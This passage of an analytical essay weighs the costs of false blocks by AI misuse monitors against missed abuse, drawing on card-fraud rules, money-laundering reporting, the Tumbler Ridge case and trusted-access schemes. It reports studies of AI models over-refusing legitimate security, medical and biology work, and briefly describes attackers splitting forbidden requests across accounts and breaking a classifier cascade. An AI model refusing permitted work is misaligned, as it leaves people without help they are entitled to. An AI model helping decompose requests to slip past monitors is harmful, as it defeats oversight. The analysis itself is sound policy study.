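The formula works for AI services, but its terms have different sizes. On a flat-rate subscription, a blocked answer loses no revenue and may save the company some computing costs, so almost all of the company's loss comes from support work and attrition. Until the company reverses a mistaken ban, Δ*q* is close to 100%, so the cost is nearly the customer's whole remaining value.

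No AI company appears to have published how many wrongly blocked or banned users cancel. The best public evidence covers what happens within a conversation. Chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare users in two public collections of chatbot conversations, checking whether they sent another message after their first was refused or after a nearly identical one was answered.

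Thirteen combinations of model and traffic had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was 9.8 points. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample selected for riskier requests.

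A simple comparison would have been badly wrong for some models. Users of Koala-13b, an older model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Companies that count cancellations after a block without adjusting for this could make the same mistake.

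Users who continue after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals appeared to make users more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Users repeated the refused request or pushed it further in 78% of their non-empty replies after a refusal.

Kireyev's drops of 3 to 17 points can't be used as Δ*q* in the formula. Kireyev measured abandoned conversations, and a user who abandons one may return the next day. The conversations also came from free research sites, and some of the refused requests were probably harmful. An earlier study of a banking chatbot, which Kireyev cites, found that about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failed exchange. But the study started with users who had left, so it can't show what share of users leave after a failure.

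Users dislike refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information rather than misuse. The study also measured only satisfaction, which in card payments poorly predicts which customers leave.

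Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers have left American models for open ones, including Chinese models, because of the restrictions, but it doesn't establish how many. When researchers run an open model on their own computers, no company's misuse monitor checks their requests, so the company they left loses any chance of spotting abuse as well as the revenue.

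### Harm that attrition doesn't count

Customers who have nowhere else to go mostly stay. In the 2016 bank study, customers in the county where the bank was dominant had about 30% lower odds of closing their accounts than similar customers elsewhere. Similarly, an AI company whose model has no equal loses the fewest customers when it blocks them, even though the blocks harm those users most because no substitute is as good. If nobody could leave in the worked example, the threshold would fall to 1.8% and the bank would decline many more genuine payments.

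Even when users can leave, the company's loss may be a small part of the total loss. Suppose a wrong block costs a security analyst half an hour of work, worth $40, and raises the chance of cancelling a $20-a-month subscription by 1 percentage point. If the analyst would otherwise have subscribed for two more years, the company loses $4.80 in expected revenue, while the analyst loses more than eight times as much. A company that counts only its own loss will set its threshold too low.

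False declines can also harm other people, particularly in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help with 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack, 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for reading logs.

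The models dated from 2024, and most of these were the models' own refusals rather than blocks by a separate monitor, so current rates may be quite different. But in a real attack, a defender who has to rephrase a question loses time while the intruder is still inside the system, and an automated defence agent may not be able to rephrase at all. Attackers can avoid the problem by using a model without safeguards. If a company is breached because its defender got no help, that company and its customers bear the loss, which never appears in the AI company's accounts.

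False declines can do similar hidden harm in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused to diagnose standard cases of inherited metabolic disease from lists of symptoms and to answer ordinary medical exam questions. These refusals came before Anthropic's August rewrite, which was meant to allow more clinical work. A doctor who is refused can usually look elsewhere and loses a few minutes, but a patient with a rare disease could wait much longer for a diagnosis because of a missed suggestion.

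Lost research is even harder to value, since nobody knows which blocked experiment would have worked. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks and describes them as a real burden on legitimate research. The rates varied widely between AI companies, which showed no sign of agreeing on how much research is worth giving up for safety. Counting cancellations would miss most of this loss, because a biologist may keep a subscription for writing emails and do the protein work by hand, and a laboratory that hears about the blocks may never sign up.

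## Who pays for each kind of error

The threshold set by the cost rule depends on whose costs are included. In the earlier example, a wrong block costs a security analyst $40 of work and the AI company $4.80 in expected revenue. Suppose a miss does $4,000 of damage to strangers. If everyone's losses count, the company should block when the chance of abuse is above 1.1%. If the company pays for none of the damage, it has no financial reason to block anything. If a court makes it pay for all the damage but it still ignores the analyst's loss, its threshold drops to 0.12%, and it blocks far too much.

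### Card payments

In card payments, the companies that set the thresholds pay something for both errors. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, so almost all of the loss falls on the bank that issued the card or on the shop. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can reclaim the money from the shop through a chargeback. For online orders, the shop usually bears the loss, and it has often shipped the goods by then. The main exception is when the shop uses 3-D Secure, the kind of identity check that Deliveroo tested. If the buyer passes, liability for fraud generally moves to the bank.

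When a shop asks for a check on an order, the bank bears the loss from any fraud that gets past it, which gives the shop a reason to ask for more checks. Suppose a fraudulent order costs the shop €90, and checking a genuine order costs it €3 on average because some buyers give up. The shop should ask for a check when the chance of fraud exceeds 3/93, or 3.2%. The bank may then decline the payment to avoid the risk of fraud. If the buyer was genuine, this costs the bank only its small fee, while the shop loses its whole profit on the sale.

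Britain has changed who pays when a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Many victims used to bear the loss because they had authorised the payment. Since October 7, 2024, the sender's bank has had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000 per claim, and the recipient's bank pays half of the reimbursement.

Suppose wrongly stopping a £1,000 transfer costs a bank £5. A bank that never reimbursed victims had no financial reason to stop the transfer. Now that each bank stands to lose £500 if the transfer is fraudulent, each should step in when the chance of fraud is above 1%. The recipient's bank, which holds the fraudster's account, has a new reason to watch incoming money. Genuine customers will presumably face more interruptions too. A separate British rule from the same month lets banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days, but they must cover any interest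 or charges the delay causes the customer, so holding a genuine payment has at least a small potential cost for the bank.

### Fines for missed money laundering

Banks have much less to lose from reporting an innocent customer for money laundering than from failing to report a suspicious one. The working paper *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) lists American fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth, all for failing to file suspicious activity reports. Regulators don't fine banks for reporting legitimate transactions. A report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. At $100 an hour, a three-hour report costs $300, so it is worth filing if it lowers the chance of a $50 million fine by about 1 in 167,000.

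*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how fining banks for unreported money laundering can defeat the purpose of the fines. In its model, a bank can pay to monitor a single transaction and get a high or low signal of whether it is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

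A bank that sees a low signal will still file a report if

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of reporting. A large enough fine makes the left side bigger than the right, however small *q* is.

In an example of the model with invented numbers, one transaction in 100 is laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $5 and a report costs $100. Because investigation is expensive, the government aims for a chance of uncovering laundering equal to ten times the probability that the transaction is laundering.

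| Fine | What the bank does | Transactions reported | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0% | 10% |
| $157,000 to $8 million | Reports high signals only | 10.8% | 75% |
| Above $8 million | Reports everything | 100% | 10% |

When the bank reports everything, the government knows no more than if it had received no reports. It must still assign a 1% chance to every transaction. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has spent money on monitoring and paperwork.

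One counterintuitive result is that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will already be investigating harder, which makes it more likely to catch an unreported case, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. Takáts argues that the United States made a mistake after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by raising fines while also investigating more.

Takáts's remedies are lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $10 million fine makes the bank report everything, but adding a $30 fee per report would make it selective again. The government could return the fees to the industry, since they are meant to discourage weak reports rather than raise money.

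### Defensive filing

The American data fit the model. According to Takáts, fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the agency that receives the reports, warned that banks increasingly believed they should file more reports to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

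Meinzer (2025) describes a more recent version of the problem in *Know your red flags*. Broader reporting duties and record fines on large financial institutions have sharply increased the number of reports investigators face.

National trends over eight years can't show that fines caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutors may have moved to terrorism cases after 2001. Reports can also help with drug or tax cases, which the laundering figures don't count. The model's worst case also depends on reports that carry no detail. Real reports describe the activity, so an agency can start with the most serious cases. Extra reports make the good ones harder to find but don't make them worthless. Over-reporting isn't inevitable either, since the number of reports fell and their quality improved in the Netherlands, where regulators relied more on informal cooperation than on sanctions.

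The model also leaves out the person named in the report. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering. US law forbids banks from telling customers about these reports, so most innocent people never find out and can't complain.

### Account closures

A bank can go further and close the account. If a customer brings in $200 a year and reviewing the account's alerts costs $500, the bank saves money by closing it even if it believes the customer is honest. Dropping whole groups of customers this way, such as money-transfer firms or charities working in war zones, is called de-risking. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that about 80% of banks along the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, but the survey couldn't show how many of those customers had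 done anything wrong.

In August 2025, a US executive order told bank regulators to look for institutions that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise those institutions where appropriate. That October, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that a transaction close to the $10,000 reporting limit doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that banks don't have to document every decision not to file one. The October clarification does more to reduce ordinary false positives, because it removes a reason for banks to file when in doubt.

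In July 2025, Britain began letting banks process suspicious payments of under £3,000 without first asking the authorities, up from £1,000. For contracts signed since April 28, 2026, banks must also give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing most accounts, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. These rules make closures slower and easier to challenge, but they don't make a bank pay for closing an innocent customer's account, so they reduce the imbalance without removing it.

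### What AI companies pay for

For child sexual abuse material, American law already treats AI companies much like banks. Online services must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, can be fined for knowingly failing to do so, and are largely protected from being sued over the reports they make. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026.

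There is no equivalent general duty to report planned violence. US law lets a company disclose a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require disclosure. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It was making child-safety reports at roughly 300 times that rate. The law probably explains only part of the gap, since a violent message may be fiction, anger or a plan, while an abusive image is illegal in itself.

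When monitors miss signs of violence, the pressure on companies comes mostly from lawsuits. In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its suit is one of several American cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in violence. Governments can also act directly, as with the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

Comparable lawsuits over wrongful blocks are hard to find. A paying customer could claim breach of contract, but the damages for a blocked answer would rarely cover a lawyer's fee. Privacy law could in principle punish a careless report to the police. Otherwise, a provider that blocks too much mainly loses customers, and that loss reflects only a small part of the harm.

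### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released her name.

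British Columbia gives a different account of the decision. Its lawsuit, filed in California on September 21, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders didn't act, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Families had filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, The New York Times (2026) reported. In a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

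The wording of OpenAI's referral rule has barely changed, but reviewers now apply it differently. Gizmodo reported that under the earlier version, human reviewers could refer a user who posed an imminent threat to others. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". However, a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote in a letter that under the new approach OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so the company may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts closed under the old criteria.

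The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that it wasn't imminent. The fault would then lie in a rule that treated "not imminent" as a reason to tell nobody. Nobody can know, though, whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February.

The lawsuits may not succeed. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, kylaleelawyer calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real. Even so, the prospect of paying damages for a massacre changes what a cautious company does. If a case like the one in June 2025 arose now, OpenAI's lawyers would have strong reason to recommend a referral.

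Liability could also lead companies to protect themselves by detecting less abuse, if courts punish them only for abuse they detected and didn't report. The case against OpenAI is strong partly because its own monitor found the account. In Takáts's model, a bank can't avoid fines this way, because the government can fine it for laundering it never looked for. The families' suits partly address this problem by also claiming that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged violent thoughts. That claim doesn't depend on whether anyone flagged the account.

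Part of OpenAI's response restricts all users. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's October announcement that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Historians and school-safety planners will therefore get less detail for legitimate work.

### How many referrals are too many?

The case for referring more people starts with the harm one attack can do. US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so an attack that kills eight people does roughly $100 million of harm. If a referral gives the police a 20% chance of stopping it, a correct referral is worth $20 million. Suppose a false referral costs $50,000 on average, counting police time and the harm to the person reported. The company should then refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 400 chance of planning an attack, even though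 nearly all referrals close to that threshold would be wrong.

But that calculation assumes that one referral doesn't affect the others. Suppose the police receive 200 reports, 10 of them about real plots, and stop 2 of the plots. The company then adds 2,000 weaker reports, 6 of them about real plots. On average, the new reports still pass the 1 in 400 test. If the extra work halves the chance of stopping any given plot, the police will stop an average of 1.6 of the 16 plots, down from 2, and nearly 2,000 more innocent people will have come to their attention.

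OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter, spread over many countries, are far too few to overwhelm the police. At this volume, the bigger worry is what happens to the people reported, as in the case OpenAI cites as a success. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had told ChatGPT for almost two months that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son, among others. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil, and police arrested him on June 19, a day before they believed he planned to act. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. The officer in charge said that everything the company reported had proved true, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

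The farmer denies any intention of hurting his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody, and prosecutors hadn't charged him by late September. He may have been days from killing a child, or he may have been detained over things he would never have done. Even a careful investigation may not settle whether a referral was a false positive, because a prevented crime leaves no proof that it would have happened.

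According to Rijo, his lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because a chatbot can draw a user further into a violent idea, and a reader can't judge the user's part without seeing both sides. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to analyse the whole conversation. Sending all of it, with the company's own estimate of the danger, would also help the police decide which reports to read first. In Takáts's model, reports lose their value because they can't carry that information.

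Takáts warned that technology would encourage excessive reporting by lowering the cost of filing. If an AI system drafted the reports in the banking example for $1 instead of $100, the largest fine at which the bank would still report selectively would fall from $8 million to about $80,000. Requiring an experienced person to write and sign each police referral would work like a reporting fee, and it would also protect the people named in the referrals.

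OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised referral counts by country and didn't say how many of its 200 referrals led to arrests or charges. That is few enough referrals that the company could ask the police what happened in each case. The answers would be incomplete, but they would show how often officers found a weapon, a plan or nothing.

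## Responses between allowing and blocking

A monitor with one threshold must either allow or block every request, even when the evidence is ambiguous. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. With this "reject option", as engineers call it, the system leaves the case undecided and passes it to a slower or more expensive process. A misuse monitor could pass it to a second classifier, a human reviewer or a step-up check, which asks the user for extra proof of identity or purpose.

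### Two cut-offs instead of one

Suppose a check costs *c* and always leads to the right decision. As in the cost rule, if *p* is the probability of abuse, allowing a case costs *p* × C_FN on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Checking costs less than allowing when *p* > *c* / C_FN, and less than blocking when *p* < 1 − *c* / C_FP. The company should allow cases below the first cut-off, block those above the second, and check those in between.

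For the €200 payment where a wrong decline costs €10, the single threshold was a 4.8% chance of fraud. If a perfect check costs €1, the bank should approve below 0.5%, check between 0.5% and 90%, and decline only above 90%. Under the condition Hu (2011) gives in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, a middle band exists only if the cost of the check, *c*, is less than C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is €9.52 here. If the check costs more, the bank should go back to one threshold.

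Real checks make mistakes. Some genuine buyers give up, and some thieves pass. Write K_L for the average cost of checking a legitimate user and K_A for the average cost of checking an abuser, including the damage done by abusers who pass. Hu's general rule then gives

lower cut-off = K_L / (K_L + C_FN − K_A)

upper cut-off = (C_FP − K_L) / (C_FP − K_L + K_A)

Suppose 10% of genuine buyers abandon the €200 payment at the check, 20% of thieves get through, and the check costs nothing to run. K_L is then €1 and K_A is €40. The lower cut-off barely changes, to 0.6%, but the upper one falls from 90% to 18.4%. Because the check misses some thieves, the bank should now block many suspicious payments that it would otherwise have checked.

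The old threshold of 4.8% lies inside the new band. The check therefore lets some buyers complete payments that the bank used to decline, but it interrupts others whose payments used to go straight through. The second group is usually much larger because most payments have low scores. Suppose 2,000 payments score between 4.8% and 18.4%, of which 160 are fraudulent, and 20,000 score between 0.6% and 4.8%, of which 300 are fraudulent.

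| Result for these 22,000 payments | One threshold | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments lost | 1,840 | 2,154 |
| Frauds that go through | 300 | 92 |
| Total cost | €78,400 | €39,940 |

The check halves the bank's cost but leaves 314 more genuine buyers without their purchase. A middle option doesn't automatically reduce the burden on legitimate users. To reduce it, the company has to keep the lower cut-off at the old threshold and use the check only on cases it would otherwise have blocked.

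With two cut-offs, the scores also have to be accurate near both, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that they don't have to be exact elsewhere. If the upper cut-off is 80%, a case that scores 88% gets the same response as one that scores 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class.

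Hu notes that the burden of a check is often harder to estimate than the harm from errors. One alternative Hu mentions is to cap the share of cases the system sets aside, much like a false-positive budget.

A middle band of scores catches ambiguous requests but can miss unfamiliar ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a case looks like both classes, from novelty, where it looks like nothing in the training data. A classifier can confidently give a completely unfamiliar request a score near zero, far below the band's lower cut-off. Catching those requests takes a separate test of how unusual the input is, and that test has the same problem as an anomaly monitor, which is that most unusual behaviour is innocent.

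### Step-up checks on card payments

The usual step-up check for online card payments is 3-D Secure. The shop's payment page sends the order details to the bank that issued the card. The bank can approve the buyer without asking anything, or ask for proof, such as a confirmation in its app or a one-time code. European law requires such proof for most online payments, but lets payment providers skip the check for low-risk payments if they keep fraud down.

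The maximum payment depends on the provider's measured fraud rate. The consolidated rule on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets these limits:

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card provider that wants to raise its limit from €100 to €500 has to cut fraud by a factor of 13. It also has to analyse each payment's risk in real time and find nothing abnormal, such as unusual spending.

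The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. Money the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, has confirmed that the rate covers payments with and without a check. It says a bank and a shop's payment provider may each use the exemption based on its own fraud rate. A provider must report to its regulator as soon as its rate goes over the limit. If the rate stays over the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until its rate has been within the limit for one quarter.

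This approach leaves the score threshold to the provider. A provider with a better monitor can skip more checks, which gives it a commercial reason to improve. But the rate measures only fraud, so a provider can comply even if it checks every payment and drives away thousands of genuine buyers. A regulator couldn't copy the rule directly for AI, because AI companies have no comparable measure of the abuse they miss.

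The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026, but its replacement is well advanced. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on December 1 and that the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. Most of the new regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* reports that the agreed text keeps the exemption for low-risk payments and describes in more detail how to apply it.

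Reliable public figures are hard to find on how many genuine buyers abandon a purchase at a check. As with declines, payment records don't show whether the person who gave up was the cardholder or a thief, but an experiment like Deliveroo's can measure the loss.

Checking every order can cost a shop more than it saves, even if the check drives away only a few genuine buyers. Suppose 0.13% of a shop's €100 orders would be fraudulent without a check, and the check stops 80% of those. The check then saves about €0.10 per order. If each lost sale costs the shop €10, checking every order pays only if no more than about 1% of genuine buyers give up.

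A check also confirms only who is paying, so it doesn't reveal that a fraudster is on the phone telling the cardholder what to do. The new EU regulation deals with part of this problem by making banks refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. When a customer raises a payment limit by app or phone, the regulation also delays the increase for four hours by default, which gives a victim time to realise what is happening. The delay also holds up customers with urgent payments, although customers can shorten it in advance.

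### A second classifier and a weaker model

Of the responses between allowing and blocking, another automatic check burdens users least, because they seldom notice it. In one version of the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier read all the traffic and sent about 10% to a second classifier roughly three times its size. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33 and the second adds an average of 0.1, for a total of 0.43, compared with 1 if the second classifier read everything by itself.

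The first threshold could be low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, since a flag there led only to a further check. Paid testers found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts, the same rate as for an earlier classifier that checked everything. That classifier cost 5.4 times as much to run as the complete system, though a newer second-stage model accounted for a threefold saving on its own.

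The main risk of a cascade is that anything the first classifier misses never reaches the second. Expert attackers outside the paid programme broke this version with substantial effort and automated tools.

Unlike a check, falling back to a weaker model gives the company no new information about the user, but it reduces the harm from both mistakes. A legitimate user gets a worse answer rather than none, and an abuser gets only the weaker model's help. The formulas for a check still apply, with K_L as the loss in quality and K_A as the harm the weaker model can do.

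In the break-in example, where a miss costs $4,000 and a wrong block costs $1, the single threshold was a 1 in 4,001 chance of misuse. If a fallback answer costs a legitimate user $0.20 in lost quality and gives an abuser a tenth of the help, the company should use the fallback when the chance is between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 500, and block only above that. Many users whose requests would have gone to the strong model under a single threshold now get the weaker one. This is one reason a company with a good fallback can accept a safety margin as wide as the one Fable 5 had for biology at launch.

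How much less a fallback model burdens legitimate users than blocking does depends on the gap in capability between it and the strong model. If the gap is small, legitimate users lose little, but the fallback also does little to hinder abusers. A larger gap gives more protection but leaves a scientist who needed the strong model little better off than a refusal would.

### Limits on whole accounts

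When OpenAI rerouted suspicious Codex accounts to GPT-5.2, the fallback applied to whole accounts. For companies that build on its models through the API, OpenAI temporarily suspends access instead. Its developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* says that a customer whose traffic exceeds set thresholds of suspicious cyber activity may lose access to the models concerned while OpenAI reviews the activity. The guide refers to a 7-day period and tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support.

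A mistaken suspension can affect fewer people if OpenAI's customer attaches a unique identifier to each of its end users. OpenAI may then suspend only the flagged user, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. If the monitor wrongly flags one user of an app with 5,000 users, a week's suspension removes 7 user-days of access with identifiers and 35,000 without them.

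OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, probably because reviewers can't go back over conversations it hasn't kept. These customers face an extra kind of interruption, since an error may cut off an answer partway through.

### Why the text of a request may not be enough

All the automatic responses described so far rely on what the user types and how the account behaves. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that this information isn't enough to decide requests in the grey zone, where the danger depends on who is asking and why. For example, a user might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but someone trying to modify a virus to escape the immune system might need to know it too.

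A company that refuses dual-use questions blocks researchers, but answering them lets an attacker break a forbidden request into a series of ordinary questions. Better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help, because the attacker isn't disguising anything. Asking users to explain why they want the information doesn't help either, since they can make up a reason. Wybitul concludes that the company needs hard-to-fake information from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, a university affiliation or a government certificate.

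Suppose 100,000 people ask the same question in the same words, and 100 of them are attackers. A classifier that reads only the question must give everyone the same score, however much it is trained, and the most accurate score is a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. With the costs above, the company should refuse them all.

Now suppose 90% of the legitimate users can get verified, but only 5% of the attackers can. Among the verified users, 5 out of 89,915 are attackers, or about 1 in 18,000, so the company can answer them. Among the rest, 95 out of 10,085 are attackers, or 0.94%. The company refuses them, including 9,990 legitimate users.

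If more than 22 of the 100 attackers could get verified, the company would have to refuse verified users too. Offering verification also makes legitimate users without it look nine times as suspicious as before.

Wybitul's premise is strongest for a single question. A long conversation contains more evidence, as tests by Pramod and colleagues showed, and an attacker has to keep up a false story throughout. But a careful attacker can split an attack into pieces and use a new account for each, and then only outside information would connect the accounts.

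Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users must provide to access each one. In an example from pathogen biology, basic facts are open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The response could also depend on the classifier's confidence. The system would refuse a request that clearly matched a category if the user lacked the right proof, but it might answer a borderline request after extra logging and review.

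Wybitul claims that access controls can be a strict improvement if the company asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse. The user can then either provide proof or accept the refusal. This holds as long as the company doesn't refuse more requests because verification is available. A monitor's designers may feel freer to block a whole field, such as biology, once researchers can apply for access, and then researchers who used to get answers without applying would have to apply.

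The proposal goes further for pathogen biology, requiring proof for some questions that models now answer. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens and treats this as an upper limit on the inconvenience. The share of users affected would be larger, because a single such query is enough to require verification. If these queries were spread evenly, 57% of users would face the check within 100 queries. They are surely concentrated among biologists and students, so fewer people would face it, but those people would need it for much of their work. However, an identity check costs under $2, and each user does it only once.

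### Trusted access in practice

For cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic both use a form of this approach, which they call trusted access or verification. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, since the user may want to fix the code or exploit it. It also acknowledges that restrictions on such requests have caused friction for good-faith users.

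OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses similar requests to illustrate the three levels of access that existed by May 2026. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a test server to run it on, but wouldn't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, also ran an exploit against a live website.

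OpenAI picked these examples, so they illustrate its policy rather than its monitors' accuracy. They do show that the levels differ mainly in what they permit. OpenAI said the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Even verified users couldn't get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

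Because verified accounts are worth stealing, OpenAI requires users of its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic has given members of the lowest tier of its own programme until December 15, 2026 to adopt such logins and stop using API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. These measures don't prevent an approved employee from misusing their access. For that, Anthropic relies on monitoring and the deterrent effect of knowing who sent each request.

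The first burden on users is delay. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is workable for a security team that applies in advance but too slow for one that first encounters a block during an attack.

Approval is also limited in scope. Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure. A firm that uses the model to test its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service, so the penetration testers whom the monitor stops most often also have the most paperwork. Companies that want to build a security product for customers on top of the model can so far only register interest. At OpenAI, each approval in the current programme applies to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and the more specialised level requires a separate application.

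Biology is further behind, and Anthropic's programme was still invitation-only in September 2026. Verification may be easier to design in biology than in security, because many countries already certify laboratories and staff to handle dangerous pathogens. But a certificate shows that someone works safely, not that they have good intentions, and a computational biologist who never enters a laboratory may not have a certificate.

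### People who can't or won't pass a check

Verification works best for people with an employer, a recognised qualification and ordinary documents. Wybitul accepts that requiring certificates available only in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests that companies work with regional authorities and approve some applicants by hand. Manual approval would help a few people, but somebody has to judge each case, and an attacker would pose as an unknown applicant with no institution.

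Even a basic identity check excludes some people. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It doesn't accept scans, mobile driving licences or temporary paper documents. These exclusions make forgery harder, but they also stop someone waiting for a replacement card from verifying their identity.

The identity check links a person's name to what they ask. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the ID document and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them for training or marketing. Its cyber programme also requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. A researcher working on an undisclosed flaw in a client's product may have good reason to refuse.

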